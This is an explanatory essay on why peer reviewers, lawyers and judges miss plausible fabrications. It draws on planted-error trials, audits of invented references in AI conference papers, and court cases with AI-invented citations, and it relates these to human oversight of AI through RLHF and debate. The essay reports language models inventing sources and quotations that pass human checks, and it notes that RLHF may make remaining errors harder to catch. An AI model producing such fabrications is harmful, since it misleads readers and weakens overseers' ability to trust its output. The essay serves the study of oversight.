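# Why expert reviewers miss plausible fabrications, and what this implies for human oversight of AI

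## What is a plausible fabrication, and what does catching one require?

A plausible fabrication is an invented claim, source, quotation or record that fits its context and reads as genuine, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Scientists reviewing papers, lawyers and judges reading briefs, and accountants auditing companies all miss such fabrications, including many they would have caught by looking them up. People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem. Language models, which produce text by predicting likely next words, write fluently and in quantity, and they sometimes invent facts and sources. AI researchers call these inventions hallucinations.

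One example comes from the reference list of a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The entry gives the title "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks", the year 2021, five authors including Rishi Bommasani and Dan Hendrycks, and a number on arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers. No such paper exists. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues could match neither the title nor the author list to any publication (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). They work for a company that sells a citation checker, so they have a commercial interest in finding such cases, but anyone can repeat this check in a minute.

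Almost every part of the entry is based on something real. Bommasani and Hendrycks are well-known machine learning researchers. Few-shot learning, which means getting a model to do a task from a handful of examples, was a busy topic in 2021. EFL is a real method that Wang, Fang and colleagues proposed in *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021) to make small models better at few-shot learning. The arXiv number is real too. Its opening digits stand for July 2021, matching the entry's year, and it leads to *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of methods for prompting language models. A reviewer who clicked would find a paper on nearly the right subject, but with a different title and different authors.

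Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, calls this pattern identifier hijacking and rates it very hard to detect. Ansari suggests that a hurried reviewer checks whether the title suits the field, the link works and the names are familiar. The EFL entry passes all three checks. But Ansari inferred these habits from the citations that got through and did not observe any reviewers. A simpler explanation is that nobody looked at the entry. This has some support, because two references whose first author was "Firstname Lastname" also got through review at the same conference.

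### Fabrication, error, poor judgement and fraud

An honest citation error usually still refers to a real publication. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found sixteen papers that cite a well-known study, AugMix, under a wrong title. They traced the mistake to a probable source, the citation button on a website that hosts conference papers. A reader can still find the study. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examines references in computing education research, uses a strict rule to separate such errors from fabrications. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if careful, repeated searches find no matching publication and the entry also contains verifiably fabricated details. A missing author or venue is not enough. Shmatko and colleagues compiled a list that is less strict. It includes a reference to a real paper with one wrong author added, two correct authors missing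 and the wrong conference named. The number of fabrications a study reports therefore depends a good deal on how it defines them.

In cases of poor judgement, the data and sources are real, but the author chose a weak method or concluded too much from the results. Competent reviewers can disagree about those choices, whereas the existence of a cited paper is a matter of fact.

Unlike plausible fabrication, fraud requires intent. The US rule on research misconduct (Federal Register, 2024) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", and it excludes honest error and differences of opinion from misconduct. Plausible fabrication is broader than this legal definition because it also covers invented references, quotations and court cases.

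A reviewer is badly placed to judge intent in any case. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) advises US institutions to examine the raw data and laboratory notebooks, look for a pattern across the accused person's other work, and ask whether most of the errors favour the hypothesis. An ordinary reviewer has only the manuscript and limited time. Ansari studied a hundred fabricated citations and still could not tell deliberate fraud from careless use of AI or honest mistake. A reader who relies on a false claim is also no better off if its author was sincere.

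Auditing standards treat intent in much the same way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its standard *AS 2401* distinguishes fraud from error by intent, but auditors look for acts that make the accounts materially wrong and do not decide whether fraud has occurred in law. The standard also says that procedures that work against error may fail against fraud. Someone who steals may also forge the supporting documents, which an honest mistake would leave unchanged. So intent doesn't change what a reviewer has to establish, but it can greatly change which checks will establish it. Checking the EFL citation exposes it as false because nobody had forged a paper to go with it.

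### Appearance, consistency and outside sources

A reviewer can test a document's appearance by checking its format, vocabulary and tone, and whether its names are familiar. This takes seconds and should catch a placeholder name such as "Firstname Lastname". It is a poor test of anything a language model has written, because the model produces citations in the usual form whether or not the cited paper exists. Xu and colleagues describe the model as combining real author names, likely titles and prestigious venues.

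A reviewer can also test consistency within the document, such as whether the columns of a table add up to the stated total, or whether the abstract gives the same figure as the results. This catches careless errors and some careless fraud. It is unlikely to catch a well-made fabrication, because a person who invents a whole table can make the columns add up. The year and number of the EFL entry, for example, agree with each other.

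The remaining option is a source check, which compares a claim with something outside the document, such as the cited case, the raw data or the bank's records. Only a source check exposes a well-made fabrication with any reliability.

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed the difference directly by watching 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact checkers quickly left the site and opened new tabs to find out what others knew about it. They reached better-founded conclusions in a fraction of the time. *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (Stanford News, 2017) describes a task that compared the largest US professional body of paediatricians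 with a much smaller advocacy group with a similar name. The fact checkers easily identified the group's position, but most of the historians thought both sites were reliable. The sample was small and the material was websites, not manuscripts or accounts, but the historians made these mistakes even though they evaluate sources for a living.

Weaker evidence suggests that people rely more on appearance as the work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers from several language models over three rounds, and reported that the raters relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. The researchers also changed the rating forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

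Source checks have limits. The source must be independent of the author. *AS 2401* warns that a third party colluding with management may send the auditor a false confirmation. A failed search also does not prove that a source was invented. Xu and colleagues searched two large databases for one cited title and found nothing, then located the paper by hand under a much longer title. A check can also stop too early, because a working link may lead to a different paper from the one cited, and a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for.

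### The chance of a catch

Suppose that a source check is the only way to expose a given fabrication. The reviewer must then select the item for review, check it against a source, recognise the falsehood once the evidence is in view, and act on the finding. The chance of a catch is the product of the four:

P(catch) = P(selected) × P(checked) × P(recognised) × P(acted on)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so P(checked) means the chance that the reviewer checks an item's source, given that they have selected the item. Multiplying the factors therefore does not assume that the steps are independent. The values must be for fabricated items, not averages over all items under review. If reviewers mainly check what seems odd, a plausible fabrication is less likely to be checked than the average item.

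Suppose a reviewer has a 0.3 chance of selecting a fabrication, a 0.4 chance of then checking it, a 0.9 chance of recognising it as false once checked, and a 0.9 chance of acting on that. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Their product is 0.0972, so of 1,000 fabrications, the reviewer would select 300, check 120, recognise 108 as false and act on 97, or about 10%. Nearly all the losses occur before the reviewer compares a claim with its source. In the table, one or two of these values change and the rest stay the same.

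| Change | Chance of a catch | Caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 97 |
| Recognition rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 10.8% | 108 |
| Source checks rise from 0.4 to 0.8 | 19.4% | 194 |
| Selection rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 19.4% | 194 |
| Selection and source checks both double | 38.9% | 389 |

Greater expertise in the subject mainly improves recognition. Recognition is already high here, so a perfect expert catches only eleven more fabrications per thousand than a good one, whereas doubling the number of source checks doubles the number of fabrications caught. Expert reviewers can therefore be fully able to recognize fabrications and still miss most of them because they check few sources.

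Experts also know where to look, so their expertise must improve selection and checking to some extent. An expert's memory can stand in for an outside source. One reference on the list that Shmatko and colleagues compiled credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, famous for a training algorithm that most of the field uses, with a paper on predicting clicks on advertisements. Many NeurIPS reviewers could have caught that from memory, but the reference still reached the published paper. The fact checkers whom Wineburg and McGrew observed were experts in checking, but they knew less history than the historians.

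The example may overestimate how often reviewers speak up after finding a fabrication. In a survey of researchers by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of the 30 reviewers said they do not thoroughly check references, and 44.4% of respondents said they either verify a suspicious reference privately or ignore it. If none of those cases led to a complaint, the last factor would fall from 0.9 to about 0.56 and the chance of a catch to about 6%. Those estimates are too low, since some private checks presumably lead to a complaint later. However, the survey relies on self-reports from a few dozen people, and people tend to overstate their diligence.

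Checking sources also takes time. After software had cleared the easy cases, sixteen researchers on the same project needed about a month to verify the remaining 2,530 suspicious citations by hand.

### Measuring a reviewer

The detection rate is the share of false items that a reviewer flags for a correct reason. A reviewer who rejects a paper for weak experiments has therefore not detected its invented reference, and the author may submit the same reference elsewhere. A false acceptance is passing a false item as sound, which some AI papers call a false positive. A false alarm is flagging a sound item as false. The PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2315* uses the similar terms "incorrect acceptance" and "incorrect rejection", although these describe wrong conclusions that an auditor draws from a sample about a whole account balance.

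The base rate is the share of all items under review that are false. If 20 of 1,000 references are fabricated, the base rate is 2%. A reviewer with a detection rate of 10% flags 2 of the 20 and accepts the other 18. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of the 980 sound references, that adds about 10 false alarms, so most authors who receive a complaint will have done nothing wrong. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

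### What the different kinds of review are for

Journals and conferences use peer review to decide which work to publish and to improve it before publication. Reviewers assess the method, the novelty and whether the conclusions follow, and they generally presume that the authors have reported their work honestly. How often they still catch invented references has to be measured.

In an adversarial procedure, a court decides a dispute on the evidence and arguments that the opposing parties present. Each side has a motive to find faults in the other's case, so the court relies on the parties to expose each other's false statements.

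A financial audit gives investors grounds for confidence in a company's accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The standard describes this level of assurance as high but not absolute.

AI developers also use human judgement earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly. The training therefore rewards what people approve of and does not penalise errors that the raters miss. Researchers have tested experimentally whether this also makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

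Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Some of these methods give the human reviewer an AI assistant that looks for faults. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either. The hope, as in a courtroom, is that an opponent with a reason to look for faults will do the checking that the judge lacks the time or knowledge to do.

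## How often do peer reviewers catch errors and invented references?

Medical journals have tested their reviewers several times since the 1990s by putting known errors into manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported. On average, reviewers reported about a third of the major errors, and sometimes far fewer. Invented references provide another way to measure reviewers, because anyone can check afterwards whether a cited paper exists.

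### Experiments with planted errors

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a leading medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' identities nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference. In the same year William Baxt and colleagues sent 262 reviewers a report of an invented trial, containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors.

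A larger experiment at the BMJ, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), also tested whether training helps. The researchers recruited 609 of the journal's reviewers. They took three published trials of ways to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. After all the reviewers had assessed the first paper, one group had a full day of training, another received a self-study package and the rest got no training. They reviewed the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

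*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later reported which errors the reviewers had found. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. They did best on biased randomisation, which more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed. Chance is supposed to decide who in a trial receives the treatment, and a biased procedure can make the groups differ from the start. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the study's context.

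Training made reviewers slightly better at finding errors, but the effect didn't last. On the second paper, reviewers with the self-study package found 3.14 major errors and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, against 2.13 in the untrained group. On the third paper the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the groups' starting scores and for multiple comparisons. At best, then, trained reviewers found about one more error out of nine. Training had a more lasting effect on their recommendations. In the self-study group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, against 76% and 74% of the untrained group. Reviewers had expected more from the training. Of the 141 workshop attendees who gave an opinion, 114 thought their reviews would improve.

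Later reviews of the evidence reached similar conclusions. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles reviews of medical research, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although results varied considerably between trials.

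Reviewers also find fewer errors when the result is positive. In 2010 Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues reported an experiment in which reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of an invented trial. The versions were identical except that one had a positive main result and the other showed no difference between treatments. Each contained the same number of planted errors, five, which Science News' *Journal bias* describes as subtle. The 210 reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version, according to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary for journal editors. They found an average of 0.41 errors (8%) in the positive version and 0.85 (17%) in the other. They also scored the positive version's methods section higher (8.24 against 7.53), although the wording was the same, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome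 bias in peer review of journal submissions*. This bias makes fabrication harder to detect, because someone who invents a result can choose what it is and will usually want a positive one.

Reviewers in the BMJ training trial reported only about a third of the errors, even though these were methodological flaws that a careful reader could find without checking sources. The figures from these trials therefore probably overestimate how often reviewers would catch a well-made fabrication.

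Some of the BMJ reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers then assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted them deliberately and looked harder for errors.

### Did reviewers notice more than they reported?

The trials count only the errors that reviewers reported, and a reviewer who has found enough to justify rejecting a paper may see no point in listing the rest. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, says she stopped early when she reviewed the paper with eight errors, unaware that it was a test. She told the BMJ that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three of them and offered a fuller list on request, but the journal never asked for one. She described this in a letter to *Times Higher Education* after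 Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, had used the experiment as evidence that peer review doesn't work. Greenhalgh is sure that many other reviewers would have done the same, and Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their own reviewers may also have stopped early.

This objection is good for reviewers who recommended rejection but much weaker for those who did not. A reviewer who thinks the authors can repair a paper has no reason to stop after a few errors, since the authors need to know everything that is wrong. If early stopping were the main cause of the low counts, these reviewers should have listed more errors than those who recommended rejection. Schroter and colleagues found that they listed fewer. For each of the three papers, fewer than 40% of these reviewers mentioned the biased randomisation.

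On the first paper, 30% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial and 42% of those who later dropped out did not recommend rejection, although the papers were so poor that Schroter and colleagues thought they should be rejected. Early stopping also probably doesn't explain why 16% of Godlee's reviewers mentioned none of the eight weaknesses. Greenhalgh's three flaws would have been more than reviewers found on average.

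The comparison can't show how many errors the rejecting reviewers noticed. Reviewers who spot fewer errors are less likely to reject a paper, so the two groups would differ even if nobody stopped early. The true detection rate could be well above a third among those who rejected the paper, but it is hard to see why it would be among those who did not.

A reviewer who stops early does the journal little harm if the editor then rejects the paper, but the errors may still reach print. In *Peer Review*, Smith describes how Stephen Lock, a predecessor at the BMJ, followed up the studies that the journal had rejected. Most appeared elsewhere, and most of the authors had ignored the reviewers' suggestions. They were even less likely to correct an error that the reviewer had seen but not listed.

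### Invented references in accepted papers

Many of the reviewers in the planted-error trials knew they were in a study, which may have made them either more or less careful. Invented references avoid this problem because nobody put them there as a test, so reviewers treated them like any other reference.

Shmatko and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and published a list of 100 invented references. Their page says in one place that these came from 51 papers and in another that they came from 53. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. The paper with the EFL entry contained twelve other invented references, three of which had arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX". Ansari counted only one or two invented references in 49 of the 53 papers, so most of the reference lists were otherwise ordinary.

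Ansari also sorted the hundred entries by how they were false. In 66, the authors, title, venue and identifiers matched no real publication. Another 27 mixed real and false details, for example by crediting real collaborators with a paper they did not write. Four attached false details to an identifier that leads to a real paper, as in the EFL entry. Two were unfilled templates, and one paired a plausible title with the name of an apparently real researcher. Searching for the title should expose most of the 66 quickly. The 27 are harder to catch because the reviewer has to compare the authors, venue and year with the real publication.

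Ansari also gave each entry a second label. In 63 cases it was for a title that suited the field, and in 29 it was for an identifier that led to a different paper. Ansari concludes that all 100 entries combined several kinds of deception and that this explains why reviewers missed them. But the 100% figure follows largely from the method, since every entry was assigned a second label, and Ansari did the sorting alone.

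In one of Ansari's cases, the authors probably kept a false reference from their own earlier draft. The reference, to a nonexistent paper on depth estimation, appears in both a NeurIPS paper and an earlier preprint, a manuscript posted before peer review. Both present a method called NFL-BA (near-field light bundle adjustment), and they look like two versions of the same work. Ansari suggests a less simple explanation, that a language model learned the false reference from the preprint and reproduced it for a different paper.

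For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) wrote a program called RefChecker and ran it on accepted papers from three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) and a computer security conference (USENIX Security). They flagged a reference as a likely invention only if the work does not exist or its author list is substantially wrong, and ignored errors in the venue or year. Usually fewer than 1% of references were flagged. Yet about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two likely inventions, and some award-winning papers also contained likely inventions.

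A small share of invented references can affect many papers because reference lists are long. If a paper has 40 references and each independently has a 0.2% chance of being invented, the chance that the paper contains at least one invented reference is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 8%.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. It found 20 papers with an invented reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025. More than half of those 275 came from EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* found 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them at one conference, SIGCSE TS 2026.

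| Audit | Accepted papers examined | Share with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% have at least one |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | about 5% have at least two |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | 0.28% have at least one |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 2.59% have at least one |
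| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS 2026 | 2.3% have at least one |

The two estimates for NeurIPS 2025 are far apart, even though Russinovich and colleagues required two invented references per paper and Shmatko and colleagues only one. Part of the gap is probably because the teams confirmed cases differently. Shmatko and colleagues say they found hundreds of invented references but listed only the hundred that a person had confirmed. Russinovich and colleagues report likely cases, which their software had checked against several databases and then by web search.

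### How one audit's 17% became 0.14%

Errors made by an audit's software can look just like invented references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026) describes how this happened in an audit of 50 survey papers about language models. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in these papers led to nothing. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter rechecked the data. The second version, from November, withdraws the 17.0% figure and reports 13 invented references among 9,012 in the same papers, or 0.14%.

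The first audit took the references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF often loses the spaces, so a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, could run into the web address printed after it. The program looked up the whole string, found nothing and recorded an invented identifier. It also appears to have mistaken pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second audit, İlter used the papers' source files, where the reference lists are intact, and reviewed the 326 doubtful entries individually with help from an AI assistant.

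İlter then looked up the 939 supposed phantoms that the first audit had flagged. Of these, 731 matched a reference in the authors' files, and none of those references was invented. The other 208 matched no reference at all. Nine of the 13 references that really were invented were in papers from which the program had extracted nothing, and it did not flag the other four. The first audit therefore detected none of the invented references, and all 939 of its flags were false alarms.

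Even with better extraction, the second audit's software included only five of the 13 among the 49 references it flagged as possible inventions. The other eight resembled real papers closely enough to count as partial matches. One of the 13 credited Self-Refine, a real NeurIPS paper, to invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the end of its title, but gave the correct arXiv number. Looking up the number would have seemed to confirm the reference. İlter found such cases by reading the entries.

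The new figure is uncertain too. İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, using a formula that treats the references as independent, but 11 of the 13 come from the same two papers. A different sample of fifty surveys, with one more or one fewer careless author, could give a quite different rate. The figure also depends on İlter's verdicts, which nobody else checked.

The correction doesn't discredit the audits in which people confirmed each case. Sakai and colleagues also started from PDF files, and their software flagged 2,950 papers. After checking these by hand, they kept 295, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms. They confirmed an invented reference in about 5% of papers with one suspicious reference and 77% of papers with four or more, because extraction errors seldom affect the same list repeatedly. *Testing Our Foundations* likewise attributes most suspicious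 references to ordinary irregularities. When invented references are this rare, someone has to check the software's results by hand. These counts are still likely to be too low, because checking flagged papers doesn't find the inventions the software missed.

### How many invented references does review remove?

To estimate how often reviewers catch invented references, researchers need to compare the same papers before and after review. Counting the invented references in published papers is not enough, because that count leaves out the ones reviewers caught.

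In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, the largest such audit so far. They searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Because real references can also go missing, through extraction errors or obscure sources, they measured how common missing titles were before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when the rate was stable, and attributed only the later increase to language models. This correction works if the other causes have not become more common since. By August 2025 the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles in medicine and biology. The share was therefore no lower in the peer-reviewed articles than in the biology preprints, although their fields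 and authors differ.

Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references. They found that 85.3% of the invented references remained, so review and editing together had removed at most 14.7%.

Reviewers presumably weren't responsible for all of that 14.7%, since some references would have disappeared because the authors noticed the mistake, a copy editor queried it or a revision cut the passage. But the sample contains only preprints that a journal went on to publish, so it leaves out any invented reference that a reviewer spotted in a paper that never appeared anywhere. Lock's experience at the BMJ suggests that such cases are fairly rare, since most rejected papers found another journal.

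It is also uncertain which references were invented, because the baseline method estimates only their total. Some may be real but obscure sources, which would normally stay in the paper and inflate the share that survived. This effect would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If half of the unmatched references were real and all of those stayed, 35.3 of the other 50 in every hundred, or about 71%, would still have survived the whole process from preprint to publication.

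The results are similar at other stages. Moderators at arXiv decide whether a manuscript is suitable for the site and do not audit its references. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were 4.5 times as common in 30,981 manuscripts the moderators had rejected as in accepted ones, but they estimate that 78.8% of invented references still got past the moderators. Journal prestige offered limited protection. In PubMed Central, invented references were markedly less common in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly more common in the bottom tenth, but there was no clear trend in between.

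The evidence for conferences is thinner. Sakai and colleagues looked at manuscripts that authors had chosen to make public while ACL and EMNLP reviewers were assessing them. In the review rounds for ACL 2025, 30% of these manuscripts contained at least one suspicious reference, compared with 18% of accepted papers. For EMNLP 2025, the figures were 24% and 19%. Review therefore seems to filter out some papers with suspicious references. However, most of the suspicious references were probably false alarms, only about a sixth of authors had made their manuscripts public, and reviewers may have rejected the papers for other reasons. According to Ansari, some ICLR 2026 submissions with invented references had received average ratings of 8 out of 10.

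### Does an invented reference discredit a paper?

The NeurIPS board did not think the findings of Shmatko and colleagues were grounds for alarm. *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes in full a statement to Fortune in which the board wrote that the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference.

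Jessica disagrees in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, Jessica argues, so conferences should treat an invented reference as seriously as an invented experimental result, even if it was an accident and most of the paper is sound. Otherwise, in Jessica's view, authors will keep leaving more of the work to language models and checking less of it. The post does acknowledge that accidents happen. A friend of Jessica's gave a model a complete and correct reference list and asked it only to change the format, but the model added a nonexistent paper and named the friend as an author alongside several famous researchers.

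The board is right that a false reference cannot make a correct proof wrong. How much a false reference matters depends on what the paper uses it for. One commenter on Jessica's post points out that medical papers routinely cite a study of how common a disease is just to support the point that diseases are bad, and losing that reference would change nothing. But if a paper relies on the cited work to justify its method or its claim to novelty, a false reference leaves the reader without that evidence.

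The board's innocent explanation is more convincing for the 27 entries that Ansari found to be part real and part false than for the 66 that match nothing, because a garbled description of a real paper should leave some trace of that paper. The arXiv rejections suggest that invented references tend to accompany other defects, since the moderators were not looking for them but still rejected a disproportionate number of the manuscripts that had them. An invented reference is therefore a reason to read the rest of the paper more sceptically, though it is weak evidence against any particular result.

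An invented reference is weak evidence about the author's honesty. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent ACL paper that has its own entry in Google Scholar and is cited by at least two published papers. An author could have copied that reference from a search engine without using a language model. Sakai and colleagues argue that conferences should ask for corrections and give authors checking tools rather than punish them automatically. That seems reasonable for a paper with one bad reference, but it is harder to defend for a paper with thirteen.

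### Was checking references ever the reviewer's job?

The NeurIPS board told Fortune that reviewers for the 2025 conference were instructed to flag hallucinations, and Shmatko and colleagues note that the conference's policy makes hallucinations grounds for rejection. But this instruction does not clearly require reviewers to look up every reference. In *Peer Review*, written long before language models could produce a reference list, Smith calls a review that checks all the references "vanishingly rare".

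Some researchers think reviewers should spend their time on things other than catching errors. In a letter, Greenhalgh criticises the BMJ for treating review as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. Sakai and colleagues describe reviewers as hidden co-authors whose role is to improve the work through discussion. On either view, a reviewer can do the job well without opening any of the cited papers.

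Time is also an obstacle. Reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent just under two hours on a paper, according to figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The median paper in the audit by Sakai and colleagues had 39 references. Looking them all up at one minute each would take 39 minutes, about a third of the time the BMJ reviewers spent on the whole review. Three reviewers would together spend almost two hours checking the same list. NeurIPS depends on volunteers, and Goldman reports that it received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 12,343 two years earlier.

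Looking up a title takes no expertise, and RefChecker did it for about four cents a paper in one large scan. Reviewers who know this have even less reason to do it by hand, and most of the reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed said they don't check references thoroughly. The 85% of invented references that survived in the bioRxiv sample therefore did so mainly because people seldom looked them up. We can infer little from that figure about whether reviewers would have recognised a fake if they had searched for it.

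## Why do invented court cases get past lawyers and judges?

Few peer reviewers look up references, and they are seldom clearly told to. Lawyers, however, have a clear duty to check theirs. Before filing a brief, the written argument for one side of a dispute, a lawyer must make sure that existing law supports it, or at least that there is a serious argument for changing the law. Existing law consists largely of earlier court decisions, so a single cited case can settle a dispute. The brief then goes to the other side's lawyer, the judge's clerk and the judge, and invented cases have got past all of them.

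The first prominent example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such cases, records that the passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, so they did not independently verify anything. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge falsely named as an author of the opinions.

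### The lawyers who draft and sign

A lawyer who reads each case before citing it cannot cite one that doesn't exist. Amir Mostafavi, who represented the plaintiff in a California employment dispute, used ChatGPT to improve two appeal briefs and did not read the cases they cited. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fake, and warned that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Mostafavi had made some attempt to check the brief. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, it also went through three other AI systems, Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the fake quotations still reached the court.

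Lawyers may also trust a source because it seems safer than a chatbot. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools, although newer versions may do better. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that traced the imaginary case to an AI answer produced during an internet search.

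Lawyers often sign briefs that other lawyers wrote. In *Mata*, one lawyer did the research and a colleague signed the brief without reading any of the cases. The signature is supposed to add a second check, but it doesn't if the signer simply trusts the drafter.

Firms try to prevent this with policies and training. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which a lawyer admitted revising a brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations. According to Brinsa, the lawyer led the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm already had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. Ignorance of the risk is therefore an unlikely explanation in this case.

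### Opposing counsel

Unlike a peer reviewer, who gains nothing by exposing an invented reference, the opposing lawyer has a client who benefits if a citation turns out to be false. This motive does lead to checks. In a New York foreclosure case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyer discovered that six cases in the borrower's opening brief did not exist. The borrower's side then cited more fake cases while defending itself, bringing the total to 23.

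In *Noland*, however, the defendants' lawyers apparently didn't notice the fabrications until the court ordered Mostafavi to explain the citations. They had won in the trial court, and they won the appeal because the plaintiff's main argument contradicted a decision of the state's Supreme Court. They could defeat that argument without discovering that the quotations supporting it were fake. Opposing lawyers are trying to win, which doesn't always require exposing a fabrication.

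Lawyers' old checking habits also help invented cases get through. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points out that lawyers could once fairly safely assume that an opponent's cases existed, though they still needed to check what the cases held. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal in *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers may have double-checked only citations that looked questionable or supported something other than a routine point. A plausible fabrication looks normal and often supports a routine point, so lawyers with this habit would leave it unchecked.

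Checking also costs money. An Oregon appeals court awarded one party more than $8,000 in legal fees for answering a brief with six fake citations, according to Mealey's *Oregon Panel Awards $8,044 In Attorney Fees For Responding To Fake Cites* (2026). A party has to pay its lawyer first and can't be sure of getting the money back.

Courts have begun to penalise lawyers who miss an opponent's fabrications. The judges in *Noland* refused to make Mostafavi pay the defendants' legal fees because the defendants had not alerted them to the fabrications. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called a similar failure "troubling" and said that lawyers must do a basic check of the cases the other side cites.

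*Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), a California dispute over a dog, had a harsher result. According to the ABA Journal, Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing shared custody. Torres's lawyer replied without questioning them and later drafted a proposed order that cited both as real, which the trial court adopted. Torres lost, then appealed on the ground that the cases were fake. The appeals court agreed that the trial court should not have relied on them, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because Torres's own lawyer had submitted the order.

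*Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) is named for the way fake cases gain credibility by passing through real legal documents. Once a judge has signed an order citing a case, later readers have more reason to believe the case exists and less reason to look it up.

### Clerks and judges

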